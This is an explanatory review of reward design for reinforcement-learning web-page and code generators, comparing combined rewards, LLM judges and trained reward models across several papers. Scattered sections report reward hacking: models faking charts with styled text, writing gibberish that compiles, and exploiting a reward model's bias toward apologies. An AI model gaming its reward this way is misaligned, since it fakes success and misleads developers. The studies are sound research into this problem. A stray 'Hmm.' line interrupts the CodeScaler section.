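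The judge also never runs the page. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores had a correlation of only 0.065 with human ratings when based on the source code alone. Adding screenshots and a rubric raised it to 0.309. Checking one specific requirement in the code may well be easier than predicting how good a page is to use, but the judge can still easily miss faults that appear only when the code runs.

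### Letting the model reread its own code

In WebVibe's method, *Interactive-SDPO*, the policy model acts as its own teacher. The method builds on the checks that a browser already runs on every rollout. Jiang, Xia and colleagues take the log of those checks up to the first failure, including the expected and actual text. They add four screenshots: the reference website before and after the failed action, and the policy model's website at the same two moments. If the page failed the render gate, they use only the error log.

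The model then receives the original request, this feedback and the code it already wrote. At each position in that code, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, without writing a new page. Training moves the predictions the model makes without the feedback towards the ones it makes with the feedback.

For each position, the quantity that training lowers is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,t) = \sum_v s(v)\,\log\frac{s(v)}{t(v)}$$

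where *v* runs over all possible tokens, *s* is the model's ordinary prediction and *t* its prediction with the feedback. Suppose the model is about to label a search field. Without the feedback, it gives "Find" a probability of 90% and "Search" 10%. The log shows that the browser looked for a field called "Search" and couldn't find it, so with the feedback the probabilities become 30% and 70%. The divergence is about 0.79. At a closing bracket that the model is almost certain of either way, it is close to zero. The update therefore concentrates on the label, although no script has identified which line to change.

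The method applies this only to the failed rollouts with the lowest rewards and adds the result to the normal GRPO update. After training, the model doesn't need the log or the screenshots.

Jiang, Xia and colleagues compared four versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, each trained for 100 steps from the same starting point:

| Feedback for the teacher | Function score, Vision2Web | Overall score, WebVibe's own test |
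|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 43.39 | 71.57 |
| Log | 46.67 | 71.55 |
| Log and one screenshot after the failed action | 49.71 | 71.21 |
| Log and all four screenshots | 50.51 | 73.74 |

The full method scored 7.12 points higher than GRPO for function on Vision2Web. The log and a single screenshot account for 6.32 of those points. The other screenshots add only 0.80, a small gain on a benchmark of 66 projects. On WebVibe's own test, however, only the version with all four screenshots improved on GRPO. The team credits the contrast between before and after, but the four screenshots also show the reference website after the action, which the single screenshot doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

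The four runs had the same number of steps but used slightly different amounts of computation, because the teacher has to process the failed rollouts again. This takes much less computation than writing the pages, since the model processes existing tokens instead of generating them one at a time.

### Code that isn't there

Methods that look for the tokens responsible for a fault have trouble when the fault is missing code, such as an order button with no code behind it. Clicking the button runs no function, so Action-Trace Credit has nothing to record. Jin and colleagues' judge can report that the feature is missing, but it is instructed not to invent a quotation or blame the place where the code should have been. If it can't locate any of a page's faults, every token gets a weight of 1 and training proceeds as in plain GRPO. The missing feature still lowers the reward, but the reward doesn't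 indicate where to add it.

Interactive-SDPO has an advantage here because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, including those the model didn't write. The teacher can raise the probability of starting the button's code at the point where it should begin. This works only if the model can connect the failed click with that point and can already write working code for the button, since a screenshot of the button failing won't teach it how.

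The methods also differ when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, which makes the advantage zero. Action-Trace Credit and the weights from Jin and colleagues both multiply the advantage, so the result is still zero. Interactive-SDPO doesn't use the advantage in its comparison, so it can learn from a group in which every page failed.

### What the scorer has to report

These methods need more from the scorer than a total. The method of Wang and colleagues needs a verdict on each action, and that of Jiang, Xia and colleagues needs the first failed check and what it produced. An overall score of 74 does not show whether the points were lost on the form, the menu or the colours.

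Using several reward signals doesn't by itself assign the reward to parts of the code. In AesCoder's expense tracker, the working date picker and the broken "Add Record" button receive the same advantage, although the agent judged them separately. But a single LLM judge can link its judgments to parts of the code if it returns more than a number. In Jin and colleagues' system, one reply from Claude Opus 4.8 covers validity, whether the code would run, and every requirement.

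Developers can also apply different rewards to different kinds of token without locating faults. *TritonRL* (2025) trains a model to plan and then write fast programs for graphics processors. Rewarding the plan for speed and the code for correctness worked better than rewarding both for speed, because correct code no longer lost reward for following a slow plan. A similar split for web pages might apply the design score to the CSS and the interactive score to the JavaScript, though JavaScript can also change the page's appearance. Outside programming, *CoCA* (2026) keeps the result for each rubric criterion separate and assigns it to the relevant parts of an answer. It outperformed ordinary rubric-based training by 4.2% on medical and scientific tasks.

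A separate model might also locate the faulty code on its own. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) uses a critic, a model that estimates at each token how well the answer is likely to turn out. In one example, a solution to a trigonometry problem sets an expression equal to 1/2 instead of 0. The critic's estimate falls at that line, before the solution reaches its wrong final answer. For a web page, the critic would have to recognise from the code alone that a button won't work.

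## Using one reward model instead

Developers can avoid browsers, GUI agents and test scripts by taking the whole reward from one model, either a trained reward model or an LLM judge. On programming problems, a trained reward model has produced better results than tests.

### Training a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same request. If $c^+$ is the better program for request *q* and $c^-$ the worse one, training lowers the loss

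$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, c^+) - r(q, c^-)\big)$$

Here *r* is the model's score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the better program scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the scores about seven times as strongly as in the first case, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

If tests have shown which programs are correct, developers can train the reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. They can also train it on single programs to estimate the probability that each is correct.

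*Themis* (2026) presents code reward models trained on more than 350,000 pairs, covering eight programming languages and five criteria. Some pairs come from commits (recorded changes to a software project) that edit one file for one purpose, so each pair reflects a single criterion. Others come from programming contests and reflect correctness, running time or memory use.

Changing which outputs a trained reward model scores highly requires new preference pairs and more training, whereas an LLM judge needs only a new rubric. Xiao and colleagues used an LLM judge for AesCoder's single-judge run, so that run's weaker results aren't evidence against reward models trained for the task.

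### What a single score saves

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that scores programs without running them. The paper compared its speed with that of CURE, a method in which a model writes tests for each problem and picks the program that passes the most tests. Both methods chose from eight programs for each of 467 contest problems. CURE took 979 seconds to write the tests and 517 to run them, while the reward model scored all the programs in 146 seconds. The reward model was about ten times as fast as CURE, or 3.5 times as fast if the tests already exist.

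The savings could be larger for web pages, because testing a page with a GUI agent can take minutes. A reward model that reads only code also needs no sandbox and avoids the errors a GUI agent makes when it clicks the wrong button. Developers can train on any request without first writing tests or building a reference website.

### Scoring a page without using it

A judge that sees only the source code has to predict how the browser will display it. An easy fix that keeps the single judge is to give it screenshots, as ReLook (Li et al.) does. But a judge with screenshots still has to predict what happens when a visitor clicks.

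*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to make slides and interactive teaching pages, including games, shows what can go wrong. Its early reward for interactive pages used several judges, but they all assessed still images of the page. In one run where games made up a third of the training batch, the model's score for games fell by 12.1 points out of 100. The team then repeated the run from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule, but with a new reward that included a script to operate the page's controls and a gate for badly broken pages. This time the score for games rose by 5.8 points.

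A larger model trained with the old reward had the same problem. Under the new scoring, its games became 36 points worse, while its other pages improved as much as those of the model trained with the new reward. The old judges had measured a drop of only 9.7 points for the games.

The early reward already combined several signals, so combining signals isn't enough if they all come from the same still images. At least one has to come from using the page. But the experiment added the script and the gate together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

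A judge that only reads the source code can still be useful. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write React apps. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes), the model learned to write a heading and a few labelled input fields, followed by gibberish. About 74% of its apps compiled, but they showed a blank page. Adding an LLM judge that read only the source code solved this. Adding another judge that looked at screenshots improved layout and legibility but wasn't essential.

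So one judge can catch failures that two automatic checks miss. But Yang, Xiao and colleagues measured success by whether apps compiled and how their screenshots compared, so they wouldn't have noticed buttons that didn't work.

### One number for many faults

When a single score covers several qualities, a button that does nothing can have little effect on it. The code judge in BoT-GRPO gives one whole number from 0 to 10 for code validity, task completion and appearance. A dead button might lower an otherwise good app's score from 8 to 7, or leave it at 8.

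Separate rewards can still favor appearance over function. With AesCoder's weights, an excellent-looking page with no working controls can outscore a slightly plainer page with one working control. But because the trade-off is in the reward formula rather than the judge's rubric, developers can at least see it and correct it with a gate or a higher weight on interaction.

Scores can also be too similar within a group for GRPO to learn much from them. When the CogEvol team took all its slide prompts from a single generator, the eight slides in each group got similar scores, and within 200 steps the model was worse than before reinforcement learning. The team also adds a small random number to the advantages so that identical judge scores don't stop the update, but this number contains no information about which slide is better.

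CogEvol's slide reward itself combined two signals, with 60% of the weight on a judge's score and 40% on layout rules. A second signal helps only if it differs between rollouts that the first one scores alike. Trained reward models rarely give exact ties, because their scores aren't limited to whole numbers. But GRPO magnifies small differences in score, so avoiding ties helps only when those differences reflect quality.

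How developers prompt the judge model may matter as much as the number of reward signals. AesCode's reward uses a checklist of yes-no questions about the page's appearance, along with six calculated scores. When Gao, Yang and colleagues replaced the checklist with one overall rating from a vision-language model, the visual score on their benchmark fell from 75.80 to 68.91. With neither the checklist nor the rating, the score was 68.12, so the overall rating added less than a point. A developer with only one judge model could still use a checklist.

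A single score also doesn't show what failed. Separate signals show the kind of fault, such as a build failure or a broken control, but usually not the line of code. A single judge can locate faults more precisely if it returns more than a score. In BoT-GRPO, the code judge also lists up to three lines that do the most harm, and training penalises those lines and the ones around them.

Asking the judge to do more can make it less reliable, though. Yang, Xiao and colleagues had the screenshot judge identify faulty lines of code as well. When the judge received the screenshot and the code in one call, the share of apps that compiled ended 23.6 percentage points below its peak. The drop was only 2.0 points when the judge scored the screenshot first and saw the code in a second call. They suggest the code biased the visual score. They ran most configurations only once, but this gap is large.

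### Errors that training finds

If a scorer consistently gives higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, the policy model can learn to exploit this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a trained reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy model can raise its score by apologising more, without improving its answers.

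*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training against an imperfect reward model can go wrong. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used those labels to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy model to score higher on one of these imperfect copies and checked the results with the gold model.

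The copy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy model and the original one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to its starting level at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. By this formula, training loses its entire gain once *d* is about 2.7 times as large as it was at the peak.

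Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the copy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a score of *s*, the expected true quality is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the noise is less well behaved or the score has errors that the policy model can learn to exploit.

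Larger reward models and those trained on more data led to higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model stopped training earlier, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on their settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and text answers, and the gold model could have had blind spots of its own. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

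Zhu and colleagues had problems with trained reward models in code training too, when they tried two existing ones on 44,000 programming problems. With SkyworkRM, a general reward model, training collapsed as answers became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly. This looks more like instability than over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising. With AceCodeRM, a reward model made for code, performance declined continuously during training.

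A combined reward doesn't remove such errors if it still relies on LLM judges. AesCoder rescales its 100-point screenshot score to run from −1 to 1 and then weights it by 0.8, so each point adds 0.016 to the reward. If GPT-5 gave every page with gradients 5 extra points, those pages would gain 0.08, almost as much as the 0.1 for a first working control. WebVibe takes half of its reward from a vision-language model, although comparing pages with reference screenshots leaves less room for bias toward particular styles.

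Rules have loopholes too. CogEvol went through five versions of its layout rules as the model learned to exploit them. One version added a penalty because the model had begun faking charts with styled text to avoid the rules for real charts. Combining different kinds of signal helps because a trick that works on one may fail on another. For example, adding color gradients to a page may raise a judge's score, but it won't help the page's buttons pass a test.

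### A reward model that did better than tests

CodeScaler is the best evidence for using a single reward model. Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with GRPO and ordinary tests on 24,000 programming problems, and kept the programs it wrote. To train the reward model, they paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They also used programs written for other problems as bad examples, so that the reward would depend on the request.

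Hmm.

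## The direct comparison in AesCoder

For web pages, AesCoder provides the most direct comparison between combined rewards and a single reward model, because Xiao and colleagues started both training runs from the same fine-tuned model.

### From base model to AesCoder

Both AesCoder models are built on open models from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The smaller one started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general chat model, and the larger one from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an older programming model. AesCoder's developers first fine-tuned both on AesCode-358K, their dataset of charts and web pages.

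To get varied requests for web pages, the team had GPT-4o write keywords for websites, games, 3D designs, data visualizations and interface components, and then 20 requests for each keyword. Many of the roughly 400,000 requests overlapped, so the team converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped the lists into 200,000 clusters, and kept the request nearest the centre of each cluster. The chart requests came from an existing dataset, VisCode-200K. Some of its code didn't run, so Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the code.

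For reinforcement learning, the team wanted prompts that the model hadn't seen. It took 20,000 descriptions from WebSight, a collection of synthetic web pages, and had GPT-4o turn each into a new request of 40 to 60 words without any layout or visual detail. The policy model therefore made every design decision itself, and the scorer determined which decisions counted as good.

The table shows the results on OpenDesign. The screenshot score is out of 100, and the interactive score is the average number of successful interactions per page.

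| Training | 4B screenshot | 4B interactive | 7B screenshot | 7B interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.26 | 0.67 | 46.27 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.13 | 0.62 | 78.45 | 0.70 |
| Then rejection sampling | 79.29 | 0.71 | 79.93 | 0.75 |
| Then DPO | 78.48 | 0.70 | 79.95 | 0.71 |
| Then GRPO, single judge | 79.03 | 0.71 | 78.24 | 0.72 |
| Then GRPO, combined reward | 81.92 | 1.04 | 81.19 | 0.94 |

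Most of the improvement in looks came from fine-tuning, before any reward training. Fine-tuning accounts for about 32 of the 35 points that the 7B model gained, and for more than half of the 4B model's 8.66 points. But it didn't improve the 4B model's interactive score, which measures function, so that score's whole gain came from reinforcement learning.

The finished 4B model scored slightly higher for looks than Claude Sonnet 4 (81.05) and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (81.03), two of the leading models of 2025. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 685 billion parameters, which scored 77.72. GPT-5 scored much higher on interaction, at 1.37.

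Both models also got better at making charts. On PandasPlotBench, where models write Python code for a chart and GPT-4o compares the result with a reference, the 4B model's average rose from 65 to 70 out of 100 and the 7B model's from 60 to 67. Reinforcement learning used only web page prompts, so the gains probably came from fine-tuning, but Xiao and colleagues don't report chart scores for models that were only fine-tuned.

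### Replacing the reward

In the ablation, the model trained with the combined reward scored higher on screenshots than the model trained with a single judge, by 2.89 points at 4B and 2.95 at 7B. It also averaged more successful interactions per page, by 0.33 at 4B and 0.22 at 7B.

Training with the single judge did little to improve the models. The 4B model gained 0.90 screenshot points over fine-tuning, and the 7B model lost 0.21, which is less than the typical variation between repeated evaluations of the same model.

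Two simpler methods did at least as well at 7B. In *rejection sampling*, the fine-tuned model writes several pages for each prompt, a scorer picks the best one, and the model trains on it as in ordinary fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, uses the best page *b* and the worst page *w*, and maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)} - \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}\right]\right)$$

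Here $\pi$ is the probability of a page under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If training makes the best page twice as likely and the worst page half as likely, the bracketed term rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

Both methods learn from pages that the fine-tuned model wrote beforehand, whereas GRPO scores new pages throughout training. At 7B, their screenshot scores were about 1.7 points higher than those of GRPO with the single judge.

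Xiao and colleagues don't specify which scorer picked the pages for these two methods. If it was the combined reward, the results suggest that GRPO makes better use of that reward. If it was the single judge, they suggest that its scores contained some useful information that GRPO didn't use at 7B. Either way, the results from these two methods can't show how much the choice of reward matters.

### Several changes at once

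The two GRPO runs differ in more than the number of signals:

| | Single judge | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the page | HTML code | Screenshot, and trying out the page |
| Points for following the request | 20 | 40 |
| Points for visual design | 50 | 30 |
| Points for structure | 30 | 30 |
| Syntax check | None | Invalid pages get −1 |
| Interactive test | None | Up to three elements |

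The single judge was apparently GPT-5 again. Its instructions are to reward floating effects and rich colour matching and to mark down misaligned text and broken images, which suits a judge that can see the page. A judge reading the code can see an image's address but can't tell whether the image loads, so it could mistake a page with plausible but dead addresses for one with real photographs.

The instructions are also inconsistent. According to them, any noticeable flaw will lead to a low overall score, such as 10 to 30, but their worked example gives 75 to a page with misaligned text and a misaligned image. A judge could follow the rule for one rollout and the example for the next, and GRPO would treat the difference in scores as a difference in quality.

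The missing screenshot, or erratic scoring, probably explains the single judge's weaker results better than the different split of points does. The single judge gave half of its points to visual design, yet the visual part of the benchmark score fell slightly during training with it, from 25.27 to 25.20 out of 30 at 4B and from 25.23 to 25.02 at 7B. The combined reward gave visual design a smaller share of its points but raised the visual score to 26.19 at 4B and 25.98 at 7B. The single judge was also told to be lenient about following the request, but the gap between the two rewards there was no larger, in proportion to the points available, than the gap in visual design.

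Xiao and colleagues have explained the result in two ways. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that it isn't enough for a judge to score code as text, and in the published version, that it isn't enough to use the judge "in a static fashion". These are different faults, since a judge could look at a screenshot and still be used statically. A cleaner design would change one thing at a time. *CommerceVibe* (2026) does this for product advertisements written as code, with three runs that differ only in the feedback.

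### Changing only the weights

The published version adds an experiment that helps to separate the causes. The team trained the fine-tuned 4B model five times with the execution weight fixed at 0.1, and divided the other 0.9 differently between the screenshot score and the interactive test. Each run lasted 150 steps. The table gives averages over five evaluations of each trained model, with standard deviations:

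| Screenshot weight | Interaction weight | Screenshot score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 80.50 ± 0.32 | 0.63 ± 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 80.01 ± 0.33 | 0.80 ± 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 79.87 ± 0.33 | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 79.28 ± 0.30 | 0.87 ± 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.88 ± 0.32 | 0.91 ± 0.20 |

The run with no interaction weight is close to the missing control. Its reward combines the syntax check with the score of a single LLM judge, but this judge sees a screenshot. The run reached 80.50 for looks, 1.47 points more than the run whose judge read the code. That is about half of the 4B model's gap in the main ablation, and the interactive test can't have caused it because that test had no weight. Much of the combined reward's advantage in looks therefore seems to come from a better design judge or the syntax check, rather than from testing how the page works.

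The result at the opposite extreme gives even less support to the code-reading judge. With no weight on the screenshot, the model scored 78.88 for looks, almost the same as the 79.03 it reached with the code-reading judge, which gave half of its points to visual design.

The interactive test seems to improve function. The run that gave it no weight scored 0.63 for function, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.62, so training on looks alone had little effect on function. Giving interaction a weight of 0.3 raised the function score to 0.80 and lowered the looks score by half a point. A weight of 0.9 raised function to 0.91 and lowered looks by 1.62 points. Because the runs differ only in their reward weights, they are better evidence for the interactive test than the main ablation is.

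However, every run included the syntax check, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without it. No run used AesCoder's own weights of 0.8 and 0.1. If the trend is smooth, a run with those weights should score between the first two rows of the table, with 80.0 to 80.5 for looks and 0.63 to 0.80 for interaction. The full AesCoder-4B scored 81.92 and 1.04, higher than all five runs on both measures.

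The most likely reason is longer training. Xiao and colleagues stopped at 150 steps to save computation, but SamuelBang's *AesCoder-4B*, their upload of the smaller model to Hugging Face, contains weights from step 335. At 64 prompts per step, 335 steps is slightly more than one pass through the 20,000 prompts. They describe the upload as a version for web pages only, so it may not be exactly the model in the benchmark, but their published reward curves also continue well beyond 150 steps.

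The difference in training length also affects the comparison between the two judges. The code-reading judge was presumably used for the full training run, and the screenshot judge beat it in 150 steps. With equal training, the screenshot judge's lead might have been larger, leaving less of the gap to be explained by other factors.

### How reliable the interaction scores are

Chance in the evaluation can't explain a gap of nearly 3 points in the screenshot scores, but the interactive scores are much less stable.

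The gain in function is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If each interactive score in the main ablation came from one evaluation and varied as much as in the weight experiment, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the gaps of 0.33 and 0.22 could easily be luck. But the other scores are too close together for that much variation. Leaving out the base models and the two models with the combined reward, the ablation has eight interactive scores, which all lie between 0.62 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The team may have averaged several evaluations, or tested all these models under the same conditions.

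The weight experiment supports the same conclusion. Averaging five evaluations more than halves the random error, so the difference of 0.28 between the lowest and highest scores is about 2.5 times its standard error. Steps of 0.03 or 0.04 between neighbouring rows are too small to trust individually, but the five scores rise in the same order as the weights, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.

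Xiao and colleagues report one trained model for each setting, so these figures don't show how much the results might vary between training runs with different random seeds. The similar gaps at 4B and 7B are somewhat reassuring, because the two base models are quite different.

### The same judges in training and testing

OpenDesign uses the same GPT-5 prompt and GPT-4o agent as AesCoder's reward. Training with the combined reward therefore optimized the two scores that the benchmark reports. The single-judge run optimized a different score, so it was at a disadvantage even if its pages were just as good.

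If the policy model had learned some feature that GPT-5 overrates, the benchmark would count it as an improvement. This is plausible, because *AeSlides* (2026), which trains models to lay out slides, found signs of reward hacking when the reward came from a model. It also found that vision-language judges gave clearly different slides similar scores, or even ranked them in the wrong order.

The team's main reply is that Qwen3-VL-235B ranked the models in the same order, but the margins changed:

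| | GPT-5's score | Qwen3-VL's score |
|---|---|---|
| AesCoder-4B | 81.92 | 91.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.05 | 90.90 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 81.03 | 90.40 |
| GPT-4o (lowest of the eleven) | 48.13 | 70.52 |

With Qwen3-VL as the judge, AesCoder's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 falls from 0.87 points to 0.22. Qwen3-VL's scores are closer together, but the lead still shrinks by more than half when measured as a share of the range between the highest and lowest scores. AesCoder's lead over GPT-5 holds up better, at 0.72 points. At least some of the gain therefore remains under a different judge, but AesCoder is in first place by a very small margin.

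Qwen3-VL is also not fully independent of AesCoder-4B, which is itself a Qwen model. Another Qwen model generated many of its training pages. If Qwen3-VL favours designs from Qwen models, it would rate AesCoder too highly relative to Claude Sonnet 4. This wouldn't bias a comparison between the two rewards, since both versions of AesCoder share that background.

Qwen3-VL never scored the single-judge version. It also did not repeat the interactive test, so all the evidence on function comes from the agent that also supplied the training reward. A model could learn to get high scores from that agent by adding large buttons that make obvious changes on the screen, even to a page that doesn't need them.

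The weight experiment partly tests whether gains in the screenshot score reflect better design. The run with no screenshot weight never received GPT-5's scores during reinforcement learning, so it could not learn GPT-5's preferences at that stage. Its screenshot score was still 0.75 points higher than after fine-tuning alone, compared with a gain of 2.37 points when that score made up most of the reward. The extra 1.62 points could reflect better design, closer agreement with GPT-5's preferences, or both.

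### What people preferred

Human judges also compared AesCoder's pages with those of four other models on 100 OpenDesign prompts. AesCoder won more than 55% of the comparisons with GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, two larger open models, and close to half of those with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The judges could declare ties, so AesCoder may have won more often than it lost against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 too.

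This is good evidence that the pages appeal to people as well as to GPT-5, but with only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Having several people judge each pair doesn't reduce this error much if one page is clearly better than the other.

This comparison also left out the single-judge version, and people might have had trouble telling its pages from AesCoder's. On OpenDesign, AesCoder-4B leads GLM-4-32B by 12.5 screenshot points and Qwen3-Coder-30B by 8.3. If leads that large produce win rates not far above 55%, its 2.9-point lead over the single-judge version might produce a win rate of about 52%. Placing that rate two standard errors above chance would take about 2,500 independent comparisons. Differences in how the pages function might be easier to notice, provided that the judges clicked on them.

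An easier test would be to have Qwen3-VL score the single-judge version's 840 pages. If the 2.89-point gap disappeared, the combined reward would mainly have taught the model to produce pages that GPT-5 scores highly. If most of the gap remained, the objection would be much weaker, at least for visual appearance.

### Weaker at ordinary programming

AesCoder's models got better at web design but much worse at other tasks. The team tested the base and finished models on LiveCodeBench, which contains recent contest problems, and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. MBPP+ has the same kind of task with stricter tests.

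| Model | LiveCodeBench | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base model | 32.5 | 86.8 | 74.3 |
| AesCoder-4B | 19.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| 7B base model | 16.8 | 83.5 | 71.9 |
| AesCoder-7B | 15.3 | 73.5 | 63.1 |

The 4B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell by over 40%. The 7B model's score fell by only 1.5 points there, but it started lower, and its MBPP score fell by 10 points.

Xiao and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning, which they say pushed the models strongly towards visual design and away from algorithms. They describe the loss as a conscious trade-off. But they compare the base models only with the finished models, after two stages of training, and give no scores for the models after fine-tuning alone.

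Fine-tuning is at least as likely a cause. It made about 8,400 updates (three passes through 358,000 examples in batches of 128), all on charts and web pages. Reinforcement learning made a few hundred, with a learning rate less than a third of fine-tuning's peak rate, and its objective limits how far each update can move the model. But AesCoder's penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model was very light, so reinforcement learning could still have caused some of the damage.

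The single-judge version has no scores on these benchmarks either, so a developer choosing between the two rewards can't tell whether one reduces general ability more than the other. If fine-tuning caused most of the loss, the choice of reward would make little difference to it, and mixing ordinary programming tasks into AesCode-358K would be a more promising fix.

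## Ablations in other systems

AesCoder's main comparison changed the judge's evidence, the rubric and the number of signals together. Other teams have made narrower comparisons by removing one signal from a combined reward and retraining the model. In one of these ablations, training made pages work better but look worse, a failure that didn't occur in AesCoder's experiments.

### Removing the interactive test

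VisRL's full reward combines a screenshot score, an interactive test and a small bonus for richer code. Tsai and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B with this reward and, separately, with the screenshot score alone.

In VisRL's interactive test, a script numbers every button, link and input field on the page. A vision-language model proposes actions from the numbered screenshot, such as typing a price and pressing "Submit". The script performs them and checks whether the expected text appears or the page changes in some other way. The score is the share of actions that succeed. Because the model proposes actions from the page itself, leaving out a requested feature does not lower this score.

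WebUIProof, the benchmark used to compare the models, tests for requested features. It has 149 ordinary web interfaces and 70 interactive 3D simulations, with about 3,000 tests written in advance. A GUI agent carries out each test and reports full, partial or no completion. Accuracy counts a full completion as 1, a partial one as 0.5, and every test on a page that doesn't build as 0.

The table shows the results for ordinary interfaces. The last column is the accuracy divided by the share of pages that built, a rough measure of how well those pages worked.

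| Model | Training | Build failures | Accuracy | Accuracy on pages that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Fine-tuning only | 56.25% | 26.08% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Then screenshot score alone | 41.42% | 38.79% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Then full reward | 36.10% | 41.80% | 65.4% |
| MiMo 7B | Fine-tuning only | 58.71% | 23.80% | 57.6% |
| MiMo 7B | Then screenshot score alone | 51.44% | 27.06% | 55.7% |
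| MiMo 7B | Then full reward | 40.22% | 33.43% | 55.9% |

The full reward did better with both models, by 3.0 and 6.4 percentage points, but the whole gain came from more pages building successfully. The pages that built worked about equally well with either reward, which is surprising because the full reward adds an interactive test of function. That test may still have helped a little, because the extra pages that built were probably more difficult.

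The 3D simulations are a cleaner test of function because all of the Qwen model's simulations built successfully. On these tasks, the full reward raised the model's accuracy only from 36.47% to 37.38%. The share of tests with full completion rose from 23.28% to 27.73%, but the share with no completion also rose slightly, from 51.00% to 52.24%. MiMo's accuracy rose from 18.75% to 20.10%, although its share of full completions fell. Differences of about one point on 70 tasks could easily be due to chance.

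The comparison may also have been unequal in sampling and filtering. Tsai and colleagues don't specify whether the run with only the screenshot score used VisRL's best-of-three sampling and early filter. Without these two aids, the full reward led to an accuracy of only 32.12% and a build failure rate of 50.32%. The screenshot-only run's accuracy of 38.79% should be compared with the full reward's 41.80% if both runs had the aids, but with 32.12% if neither did, in which case the full reward did worse by 6.67 points.

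A second experiment is less affected by this problem because it varies only the weights. Tsai and colleagues kept the weight of the code features at 0.1 and moved weight from the screenshot score to the interactive test. The share of pages on which every proposed action succeeded rose from about 28% to about 37%, and the share that built successfully rose from about 58% to about 64%. The visual score was highest when the screenshot score had most of the weight. AesCoder's weight experiment showed the same trade-off between appearance and function with a different model and agent.

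Tsai and colleagues also trained the model on each signal alone. Training on only the interactive test produced pages that responded well but looked plain, while training on only the screenshot score produced pages that looked good but worked poorly. The full reward gave the most balanced results, but the paper shows these runs in a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much responsiveness or visual quality the model lost by training on the full reward.

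People agreed with the testing agent on 85 of 100 results from the Qwen model trained with the full reward. This supports the benchmark's scores for that model, but nobody did the same check for the model trained on screenshots alone.

### Training on each score alone

Lu and colleagues report exact figures for removing each of WebGen-Agent's two reward signals in turn. In WebGen-Agent, the policy model builds a website over several steps and gets feedback after each one. A vision-language model grades a screenshot from 0 to 5. If the policy model then judges the appearance good enough, a GUI agent tests the requested functions, and the result gets a grade from 1 to 5. The step's reward is the sum of the two grades.

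Training also computes a separate advantage for each step by comparing its reward with the rewards of all steps in all rollouts for the same prompt. It can therefore reinforce a good early step even if the model makes the website worse later.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 700 examples and then trained it with three versions of this reward. WebGen-Bench tested the results with 101 website requests and 647 functional tests:

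| Reward after fine-tuning | Functional accuracy | Appearance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Screenshot grade | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| GUI agent's grade | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Both | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Used alone, the screenshot grade raised functional accuracy by 1.3 points and the GUI agent's grade raised it by 1.5. Together they raised it by 6.5 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. It is also odd that the GUI agent's grade alone improved function hardly more than the screenshot grade did.

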